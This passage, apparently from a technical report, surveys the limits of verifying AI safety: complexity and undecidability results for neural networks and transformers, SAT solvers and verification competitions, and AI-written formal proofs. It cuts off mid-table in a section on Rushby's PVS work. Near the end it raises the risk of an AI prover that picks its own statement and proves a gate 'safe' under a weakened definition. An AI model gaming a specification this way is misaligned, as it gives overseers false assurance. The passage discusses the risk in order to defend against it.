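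The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and one output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Sälzer and Lange identify one easy case, where the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Checking then takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

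### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In an attention layer, each position scores the other positions and takes in more information from those with higher scores. Language models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, but theorists often study hard attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score.

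The basic question for a verifier is whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. Many safety questions reduce to it. For example, to verify that the transformer never accepts a text with a certain fault, a program can search for a text that has the fault and that the transformer accepts.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no program can determine, for every transformer encoder, whether it accepts at least one text. An encoder reads a text and accepts or rejects it without writing anything. The encoders in the proof use hard attention and receive, for each position i, both i and the sum of the whole numbers up to i. The proof covers both exact arithmetic and arithmetic in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

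The same result holds for even simpler transformers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about word order can test equations about how often each token occurs. For example, one could accept exactly the texts in which the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's, such as a text with three a's and two b's. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text means deciding whether its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no program can do this for every equation. The paper assumes exact fractions, but notes that its main construction also works when the number of bits grows logarithmically.

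Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique hard attention, where each position copies information from the single highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost. A program can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The weights may be any fractions, but the problem is just as hard if all numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits. Real hardware also stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

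The proof works because a small transformer can check the record of a very long calculation. Suppose a text lists the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111, with a marker after each. Every marker attends to the previous marker and checks that the number has gone up by one. With N bits instead of four, a transformer of size polynomial in N can check a row of 2^N entries. The text contains many such rows, each giving the contents of a computer's memory at one step. Each entry attends to the most recent entry with the same number, which describes the same memory cell one step earlier, and checks that the change was correct. Some of these transformers accept no text shorter than 2^(2^N) tokens, which for N = 10 is about 2 × 10^308.

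No real model can read a text that long. With a limit of n tokens, the problem becomes decidable for every transformer whose output a program can compute. The table lists the results by model and precision:

| Transformer | Precision | Length of text | Deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with hard attention and detailed position numbers | Exact, or logarithmic in the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
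| Softmax, two attention layers, no word order | Exact fractions | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unique hard attention | Any fractions, or a fixed number of bits | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard attention that only looks back and picks the leftmost position | Any fractions, or a fixed number of bits | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder with any position numbers | Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
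| Classes that include the encoders in the top row | Any that a program can compute | At most n tokens | NP-complete relative to n |

The limit on length does not make an exhaustive search feasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

### Rice's theorem

An AI agent runs code and stores results, so its behaviour may depend on any calculation that a computer can do. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with softmax attention can also do any such calculation by itself if there is no limit on the number of intermediate steps it can write out.

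In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it.

No verifier can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever send out a customer record. Given any program P, an engineer can write a program Q that runs P internally, with no access to mail or the web, and sends out a record if and only if P stops. A verifier that gave the right answer for every program could therefore decide which programs stop, which Turing proved no program can do. The same construction works for other properties, with a suitable action in place of sending a record.

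The theorem assumes that the verifier answers "yes" or "no" for every program. A verifier that may also answer "don't know" can be useful without ever being wrong. It could approve only programs that contain no instruction for sending anything, and answer "don't know" for the rest, including many harmless ones. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange likewise say that their result on encoders does not rule out incomplete methods, which fail to confirm some true claims.

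Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states, so a program without outside input either stops within 2^b steps or repeats a state and runs forever. In principle, a larger computer could find out which by running the program for 2^b steps, but this is impractical even for one kilobyte of memory, which has about 10^2466 possible states.

### From every system to one system

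Rice's theorem implies that every verifier fails on some program, but different verifiers may fail on different programs. An engineer with one system needs a proof only for that system. Such theorems therefore do not show that a particular AI system cannot be verified, though some people think they do.

Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms that a verifier uses, and sends out a customer record only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe. But Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, so the verifier cannot prove the program safe. Stronger axioms can prove it, but then someone has to trust those axioms. An office assistant is unlikely to contain such a program, and a theorem about all programs gives no reason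 to think that the assistant resembles one.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, show that verification can be much harder in general than in ordinary cases. They study C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute by counting. For instance, a C-RASP program can recognise correctly nested brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. No verifier can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether the program accepts any input at all.

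Testing on short texts does not solve the general problem either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that there is no computable bound on how long training texts must be to guarantee that a learner of C-RASP programs handles all longer texts correctly. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains that any such bound must grow faster with program size than any computable function. Computable bounds do exist for fixed-precision transformers.

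Jiang and colleagues nevertheless built a working verifier, which translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for control systems, and passes the result to a model checker that uses SMT solvers. Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark. The benchmarks are small formal languages, far simpler than anything a language model does. The undecidability theorem still covers them, but it did not prevent the proofs.

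### What faster computers would change

More computing power helps only a little if a program verifies ReLU networks by going through every case. A computer twice as fast can handle one more unit in the same time, and one a billion times as fast can handle about thirty more. A better method could help far more. If P equals NP, some program can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time.

No polynomial-time method exists for the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, even if P = NP. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably need more than polynomial memory, and a program that runs in polynomial time can use only polynomial memory. Small enough cases are still solvable, and a faster computer can solve somewhat larger ones.

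A verifier cannot decide every case of an undecidable problem, however fast it runs, but more computing power lets it search for longer proofs and so settle more cases.

### Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims to have found a limit that does not depend on computing power and applies even to single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan uses x to encode an input, the AI system's output and a policy, and P(x) to mean that the output obeys the policy.

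If a verifier proves only true statements and a program can list its proofs, then for every large enough n the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) holds and K(x) is greater than n". If it could, a short program could go through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program consists of the number n, which takes only about log n bits, and a fixed amount of other code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. This contradicts the proved statement that K(x) is greater than n, which means that no program that short can print x.

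This argument is correct, but it does not depend on P(x). It would work equally well for the statement "x equals x, and K(x) is greater than n". Gregory Chaitin had already proved in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that the complexity K(x) exceeds some limit.

Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This conclusion requires P(x) itself to be unprovable, which does not follow from the theorem. Suppose the policy requires the output to begin with a 0. A verifier can confirm compliance by checking the first digit, even if the rest is a million random digits. Half of all outputs comply, so the example also meets the paper's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. More generally, if a program can always determine whether an output obeys the policy, the record of its calculation is a proof.

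Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is a sensible design, but it presupposes that such a proof exists. If the paper's conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that perfectly safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible, and supports this with five groups of theorems. The central result about verification is correct. For any logical formula with m true-or-false statements, Yao defines a system whose inputs are the 2^m ways of assigning true or false to those statements. The system acts safely on an input exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. It is therefore safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. If the formula is ever false, at least one of the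 2^m inputs is unsafe, so the problem is equally hard for any permitted error rate below 2^(−m).

A permitted rate of one in a billion falls outside this hard region once a system is complex enough, although Yao says the opposite. The bound 2^(−m) shrinks as m grows, and from m = 30 it is below one in a billion, so the proof no longer applies to that rate. The proof does apply up to m = 29, but a computer can then try every input, since there are at most about 540 million.

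For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resemble actual use. Yao objects that average rates are misleading for highly capable systems, because such systems may seek out the rare inputs on which safety fails. That is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input, and the coNP theorem then applies, though only to worst-case systems.

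According to another theorem, safe ReLU networks have measure zero, so random weights would have no chance of being safe. In the paper, a network is robustly safe if its safety margin is at least ε. Yao claims in the proof that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push the margin below ε. This is false for a network with a margin of 2ε. Yao treats the margin as changing continuously with the weights, so all sufficiently small changes leave it above ε. Such a network is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, and together they have positive measure.

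The paper's own experiment also shows that safe systems can be rare without having measure zero: 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard threshold. Two further theorems, that training almost never reaches a safe system and that no finite dataset can guarantee one, depend on the safe set having measure zero. Yao also tries to extend the impossibility results from perfect safety to small error rates, but the proof treats the systems that meet a looser error limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the stricter set is contained in the looser one.

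The paper also describes a hidden trap in which a secret cryptographic key determines which inputs cause a catastrophe. Detecting the trap supposedly takes exponential effort, but it goes off on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about once in a thousand times. A trap on a single secret input would be much harder to find by testing. Yao separately proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails on another input. That theorem is correct, and it is a reason to examine how a system works instead of relying only on tests.

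### Choosing a system with a proof

A developer can choose a design together with its proof instead of verifying whatever system someone hands over. Yao's list of ways forward includes limiting what systems can do and making them safe by construction. In the office example, the gate could refuse every message to an address outside the company. An engineer could then prove, without defining "customer record" or examining a neural network, that no record leaves by mail. However, staff could no longer use the assistant to write to customers.

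Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot count to the enormous numbers in their proof and may therefore be easier to verify. Jiang and colleagues learn a C-RASP program directly from examples, so that their verifier can take it as input. They don't start from a trained transformer, because the known translations into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers.

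Most AI systems instead come from training, which selects weights that perform well, whether or not anyone can prove anything about them. Yao's strongest point is that people use machine learning where they cannot write down the rules. The company trains a network to recognise customer records because nobody can define exactly what counts as one. Without that definition, which faster computers would not supply, an engineer cannot even write premise G as a formula.

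Yao takes this to mean that safety through machine learning is impossible, but a safety case needs only the premises that support its top claim, not every rule of good behaviour. A simple component can sometimes guarantee those premises, as the strict gate does. This works much less well for a claim such as "the assistant never gives customers misleading advice", because a component that enforced it would have to judge the advice, and developers would probably have to train that component too.

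## Measured performance of solvers and AI provers

Someone has to run a program to find out how long it will take on a particular safety argument, because worst-case theorems do not predict this. Researchers test such programs every year in public competitions. SAT solvers settle many formulas with millions of statements, and other programs prove claims about small neural networks. In 2026, AI systems also began to write proofs on a scale that human experts could not match.

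### Learning from a dead end

Most SAT solvers today use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. Like the 1962 procedure of Davis, Logemann and Loveland, it alternates between guessing a variable's value and quickly deriving the values that follow. But when a guess fails, the solver also identifies the cause and adds a clause to the formula that rules it out.

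Suppose an engineer wants to know whether five switches, a to e, can be set to satisfy seven clauses at once. In a clause, "c" means switch c is on, and "not c" means it is off.

1. not c, or d
2. not c, or e
3. not a, or not d, or not e
4. c, or d
5. c, or e
6. a, or b
7. a, or not b

No clause forces any switch at the start, so the solver guesses that a is on. That forces nothing, so it guesses that b is on and then that c is on. It can now propagate, which means deriving what the guesses force. Clause 1 forces d on and clause 2 forces e on, but having a, d and e all on violates clause 3.

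The solver traces this conflict back to its causes. Switches d and e are on only because c is, so a and c cannot both be on. The solver adds this as clause 8, "not a, or not c". Switch b was not involved in the conflict, so the solver returns to the point where only a was on, and clause 8 immediately turns c off.

With c off, clauses 4 and 5 turn d and e on again, and clause 3 fails again. The only remaining guess is a, so the solver learns clause 9, "not a", and starts over with a off. Clause 6 then requires b to be on, and clause 7 requires it to be off. No guess is left to undo, so no setting of the switches satisfies all seven clauses.

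A solver that undid only its latest guess would have kept b on while it tried both positions of c. It would then have turned b off and run into the same two conflicts again. With 20 irrelevant switches instead of one, it could run into those two conflicts about a million times.

Each learned clause comes from a few resolution steps. Clause 8, for example, is derived by resolving clause 3 with clause 2 and then resolving the result with clause 1. Haken's bound on resolution proofs therefore also limits these solvers.

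### The 2026 SAT Competition

The SAT Competition compares solvers on a new set of formulas each year. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets a limit of 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per formula for the main track, which is for solvers that run on a single processor core. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by a research group in Karlsruhe that develops the parallel solver Mallob, gives the results for July 2026:

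| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The main track's rules call for 300 to 600 formulas, so its winner solved between 46% and 92% of them. More hardware mostly produces the same answers sooner. The cloud track allows 32 times as much total processor time per formula as the main track, yet its winner solved only 25 more formulas.

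The share of formulas solved depends heavily on how the organisers choose them. According to the SAT Competition's announcement, each team in the main track has to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten of these must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute to solve, but the team's own solver must be able to solve them within an hour. The competition therefore excludes many of the easy formulas that engineers meet every day, and many that are too hard for current solvers.

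SAT Competition results from different years are not comparable. The winner of the parallel track in 2025 solved 337 formulas, but from a different set than in other years. To measure progress, Biere (2023), who develops SAT solvers, ran the winners from many years on the same machines and formulas.

### Why large formulas can be easy

The formulas range from puzzles with a few hundred statements to hardware designs with millions, and the large ones are often easier to solve. A formula that describes a chip or a program keeps the structure of its design, so most statements follow from a few others by propagation, and most clauses connect statements within one module. A clause learned about one module stays useful whatever the solver guesses about the others.

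Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman gave one explanation in 2003. They looked for backdoors, which are small sets of statements that leave only easy work once a solver has correctly guessed whether each is true or false. A planning formula with about 6,800 statements had a backdoor of only 12. Twelve statements have 4,096 combinations to try, however large the rest of the formula is. But finding a small backdoor can be hard, and nobody has found a measure of structure that reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

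Small crafted formulas can be hard because they lack this structure. In a random formula, every statement may interact with every other, so a learned clause seldom helps elsewhere. The example of eleven agents on ten machines has plenty of structure, but resolution cannot exploit it. The ten machines are interchangeable, so a person would assume, without loss of generality, that agent 1 runs on machine 1. The winners of the main and parallel tracks in 2026 both used Satsuma, a tool that finds such symmetries and adds clauses to remove them.

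Safety arguments probably resemble the industrial formulas. Most of their steps are Horn rules, which a solver handles by propagation alone, and the alternatives usually concern one component each. Competitions have no category for safety arguments, so the comparison is a guess based on their form.

### Certificates

If a solver finds an assignment that satisfies a formula, anyone can check it. The answer "no assignment exists" is harder to trust, since solvers are complicated programs with bugs. For a safety argument, this is the answer that matters, because it means the argument is valid.

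Solvers therefore write a certificate of unsatisfiability, which is essentially the list of clauses they learned. For the five switches, the list contains clauses 8 and 9. To check clause 8, a checker program assumes the opposite, that a and c are both on, and propagates. Clauses 1 and 2 then force d and e on, which violates clause 3, so clause 8 must hold. To check clause 9, the checker assumes that a is on and uses clause 8 along with the others. Finally, it propagates from clause 9 alone and reaches the contradiction about b. The checker can be far simpler than the solver because it never has to guess.

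The SAT Competition's main track requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers, and Biere reports that the results became much more trusted once proofs were mandatory. The competition's *Output Format* lists several checkers that have machine-checked proofs of correctness. Some certificate formats, such as VeriPB, allow more than resolution. VeriPB can express arguments based on counting or symmetry, so it has short certificates for the agents-and-machines problem.

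Certificates can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue with no triple all one colour if n is at most 7,824, but not if n is larger. The solver split the problem into about a million cases and took two days on 800 cores. The certificate took up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for a person to read, but a program checked it.

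Checking also takes time. SAtRes entered a version of Mallob that checks its proof while it searches. This version solved far fewer formulas than the main one, though it also used a different underlying solver. In the same month, the group presented a format that lets many processors write and check parts of one proof at the same time.

### Verifying neural networks

The same kind of competition exists for neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the regular track. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit, which averages a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182.

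The units have too many on/off patterns to check one by one, so the best tools first calculate a range for each unit's sum. If the allowed inputs keep a unit's sum between 0.2 and 3, the unit is always on and needs no case split. The tools split only on units whose range crosses zero, and recalculate the ranges after each split. When the allowed inputs are small variations of one image, this can leave few units to split on.

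These are some of the networks and claims:

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | Every point in a box around known paraphrases gets the same label |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | In a given range of positions and speeds, the network does not give a certain wrong advice |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | A change of at most 1/255 in each colour value does not change the label |
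| Classifying images with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | Changing certain pixels slightly does not change the label |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the same aircraft networks. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows less than two minutes for each check.

The 94% overstates what verifiers can do, because almost a third of the problems come from the sentence filters alone. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple settled 46%. One of the organisers also ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 claims about six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the claims overall and on 14% for the worst network. Many of the claims it settled were false. One classifier labels 84% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% of all the test images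 that small changes keep the label correct.

Frontier models are much larger than the networks in the competition. By 2025 some openly available language models had about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the competition's largest network. Their architecture is also harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proposers of the transformer benchmark cut their models to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. These simplified models classify only about 60% of their images correctly.

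The claims are also narrower than a safety case needs. The sentence filters are the most similar to the office assistant's gate. One is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a machine. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around these lists. A tool can prove that the filter labels every point in the box correctly. But other paraphrases may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A similar proof for the gate would cover only variations of known customer records, so it would not prove premise G, which is about every record.

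Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They include some problems with known answers, such as 3-SAT formulas written as networks. On other problems, they notice a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. Unlike SAT solvers, the tools do not have to supply certificates for their proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

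Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, so a network can behave differently from its mathematical description when an output is very close to a threshold. The organisers specified which software evaluates counterexamples so that such cases are reproducible. A safety case would likewise have to specify the software and hardware, or require a margin larger than any rounding error.

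Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, against the winner's 2,344. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Does splitting a system save work?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to avoid the explosion of joint states by checking one part of a system at a time. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested whether it does. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two groups of components, which gives 511 divisions for a system with ten components. A learning algorithm produced the assumption that connects the two groups, so the results did not depend on anyone's skill at writing assumptions. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated components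 until the verifiers could no longer handle them.

The study described its results as "discouraging". Checking a system in parts handled a larger system than checking it whole in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. An engineer who had to guess a good division without trying all of them would presumably do worse.

People who write the assumptions themselves have had more success, but this takes more manual work. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) expected the method to help with large verification problems, but found that it "depends critically on the construction of suitable abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for a component's surroundings. Later researchers tried to automate more of the work. In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Zhu, He and colleagues propose a way to divide a system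 automatically. In 2010 Yu-Fang Chen and colleagues described three families of systems on which a different way of learning assumptions was faster than a good check of the whole system.

This does not contradict the 2008 study, which tried every division and also found a few favourable cases. The three chosen families show that large savings are possible, but the 2008 results show that they were rare with the methods of the time. Nobody seems to have repeated the full trial with newer tools, so a developer cannot yet count on saving computing time by dividing a system. There are other reasons to divide one. If the mail tool changes, for example, an engineer has to check only the new mail tool against the old assumption, and if it meets that assumption, the proof about the gate remains valid.

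### Proofs by AI

Proof assistants can express almost any argument, but someone has to supply the proof. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the formal verification company Galois, describes an early stage in automating this work. Claude Code could complete many complex steps on its own but still needed a human "project manager".

Shortly before its November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic released an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader form of an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson remarks that the Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP certify the result well beyond what mathematicians normally require of a journal article. He also reports a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight connecting all points of a network. It runs in linear time without random choices, which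 solves a problem that had been open for decades. An AI model supplied the main ideas, and the three researchers checked and simplified the argument.

Proofs about software matter more for safety arguments. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) calls formal verification the gold standard of software correctness and says almost nobody could afford it. Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

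The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude had to prove, for 239 entry points, that no input below 64 megabytes causes a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says this means that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).

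The proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. While searching for proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat.

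The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor, so they do not rely on the compiler that produced the code. They assume a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, and the guarantees may fail if a real chip or Linux system behaves differently from the model. Most phones and laptops use other processors, for which the same library compiles to different machine code that the proofs do not cover. The proofs also do not cover larger inputs or functions that the entry points never call.

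A program can satisfy the property and still do the wrong thing. For example, a gate that never crashes but lets every customer record through would pass. Such errors are called logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proving more requires a description of what the program should do. The zlib compression format has such a description in a public standard, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to it, as OpenNET also reports.

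### What people still have to check

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem has its intended meaning, so someone has to compare the theorem with the claim in the safety case. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote a definition of it in a few lines for Lean's mathematical library years ago.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes how the Lean theorems on the Exponential Time Hypothesis differed from the papers. OpenAI's Lean theorem has a weaker bound than its paper, with the square of log log n in place of log log n, but it still refutes the hypothesis. The Lean theorems from both OpenAI and Anthropic count steps on a theoretical machine, while both papers also state times for a model of an ordinary computer. The argument connecting the two was informal until Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher,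 reported machine checks of it on November 6. Toledo notes that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook definition "remains a reading, not a theorem".

In software, the formal statement itself may be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) examined a verified cryptographic library by Cryspen, a company with which it was in a public dispute. It reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification for one step of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys. The specification is the mathematical description that the code was supposed to match, so no proof of a match could have revealed the error. An engineer can catch such errors by running the specification on the standard's published examples.

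Premise G would be much more exposed to this problem, because no standard defines a customer record. If an engineer specifies that the gate refuses every message containing a full row of the customer table, a prover may find a proof within minutes, even though a screenshot of the same row gets through. One useful test for whether the formal statement is too weak is to write down several obviously bad gates, such as one that ignores attachments, and confirm that the statement rules them out.

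The reviewer also has to check the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that let the company derive a contradiction in Lean, and therefore prove any theorem. The derivation used native_decide, which lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result. Lean's developers fixed the main fault about three hours after the report and a remaining one five days later. A single command lists the axioms behind any Lean theorem. Proofs in ordinary mathematics usually rely on three standard axioms, but the list for this proof included a fourth, which native_decide had added. A reviewer who sees it knows that the proof also relies on Lean's compiler.

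Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq keep the kernel, the part that checks proofs, small enough for experts to examine, and other people can write a second checker to compare with it. But the program that finally runs depends on more than the kernel. A post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs in lean-zip, a verified compression library. One was in the module that reads file headers, and nobody had proved anything about that module. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. Neither bug was in the proved parts, which compress and decompress data. The post cites a 2011 study of the CompCert compiler that also found errors only in the parts without a proof.

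It is easy to overlook which parts of a system a proof leaves out. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that generates proofs of its own computations. The verification had established strong security properties for certain parts, but the review describes gaps that were discovered only later, in addition to the limitations already known. A safety case that cites a proof should therefore list the components the proof covers and treat the correctness of everything else as a separate premise.

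### Cheap proofs in a safety argument

In the office argument, premises M (all mail passes through the gate) and W (the web tool cannot upload anything) are claims about ordinary code. Until recently a company would have tested these premises, because proving them could cost more than the assistant. It can now consider having an AI system prove them. Suppose this reduces the doubt about M and W from 5% each to 1% each, while G and C stay at 5% each. The doubt that remains about M and W is mainly about whether the formal statements are right. The chance that at least one premise fails is then at most 12% instead of 20%. Most of that 12% comes from C, the list of exits, and from G if the gate contains a trained network, so proving M and W again would not reduce that part.

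Faster proofs also make it easier to keep a safety case up to date. A proof about the mail tool's code does not cover next week's version. When every proof took experts months, a developer could hardly repeat it for each update. An AI prover can attempt the new proof overnight, and if it fails, engineers know which premise to check before they release the update. They still do not know whether the premise is false or just hard to prove, because an AI prover, unlike a SAT solver, may stop without a proof or a counterexample.

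AI systems could also propose the assumptions for assume-guarantee reasoning, which Henzinger and colleagues found hard to construct. This would be fairly safe, because the checker confirms both that the gate works under the assumption and that the mail tool meets it. A poor suggestion wastes computing time but cannot cause the checker to accept a false conclusion.

Solvers and AI provers help only with claims that people can state formally. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but the errors in verified software support their argument.

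If an AI prover can also choose the statement it proves, it can succeed in proving that the gate is safe by writing a definition of "safe" that is easy to satisfy, and the proof will still pass every check. The no-crash project largely avoided this risk because its statements came from existing fuzz tests. A company can do the same by having people write and test the formal statements before the prover starts, and by not letting the prover change them.

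## Trials that put safety arguments into formal logic

Writing the office argument in logic took only seven letters and three rules. Real safety arguments run to many pages of English, and since about 2009 researchers have tried several ways of putting them into a form a program can check. These methods differ mainly in how much of the English they translate into logic, and a program can find mistakes only in the translated part.

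### Three hazards in PVS

In 2013 Rushby returned to Holloway's control system with three hazards and worked through the prose argument paragraph by paragraph. It offers this evidence:

- H1: formal verification shows that the developers have eliminated this hazard.
- H2, a catastrophic hazard: a fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a million per year.
- H3, a major hazard: a fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a thousand per year.
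- Software: the developers built the primary protection system to integrity level 4 and the secondary one to level 2. (A higher level demands a stricter development process.)

The last item fills the sixth paragraph. When Rushby started to formalise the argument, he found that this paragraph did not connect to the rest. The claims about H2 and H3 are based on the fault trees, with no explanation of what the integrity levels add. Rushby guesses that the fault tree for H2 relies on an assumed failure rate for the primary system's software, and that development to level 4 is supposed to ensure that rate. A human reader can easily supply such a link without noticing that it is missing.

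The formal version marks each premise with one of two keywords. POSTULATE is for premises that rest on evidence:

- H2 is catastrophic, and H3 is major.
- The developers worked to level 4 for H2 and to level 2 for H3.
- The system's hazards are exactly H1, H2 and H3.

AXIOM is for rules of reasoning:

- A hazard is handled if it is catastrophic and the developers worked to level 4, or if it is major and they worked to level 2.
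- A system is safe if each of its hazards is handled.

PVS treats the keywords "postulate" and "axiom" as synonyms, but the difference matters to reviewers, who should check the documents behind a postulate and judge whether the reasoning in an axiom is right. From these premises and a similar treatment of H1, PVS proves that the system is safe.

After the repair, the first axiom requires only level 2 for H3, so the fault tree's figure of one in a thousand is no longer used. In the prose, the fault trees supported the claim and the integrity levels were not connected to it. The formal version reverses these roles, and PVS cannot detect the change because the prose is not part of its input.

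### Doubts that reviewers can switch on

Reviewers may also worry that both protection systems could fail on the same occasion. Rushby therefore adds a fourth hazard, H23, for H2 and H3 occurring together, and a rule that handling H2 and H3 separately also handles H23. The proof succeeds again, but it relies on the new rule, which a sceptic would question.

To let reviewers test such doubts, Rushby writes each premise p as "if no defeater d, then p". All the defeaters start as false, so every premise applies. When a reviewer sets d to true, the condition fails and PVS can no longer use p. Rerunning the proof then shows whether the conclusion depended on it. Rushby plays through an exchange about H23:

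| Move | Does safety still follow? |
|---|---|
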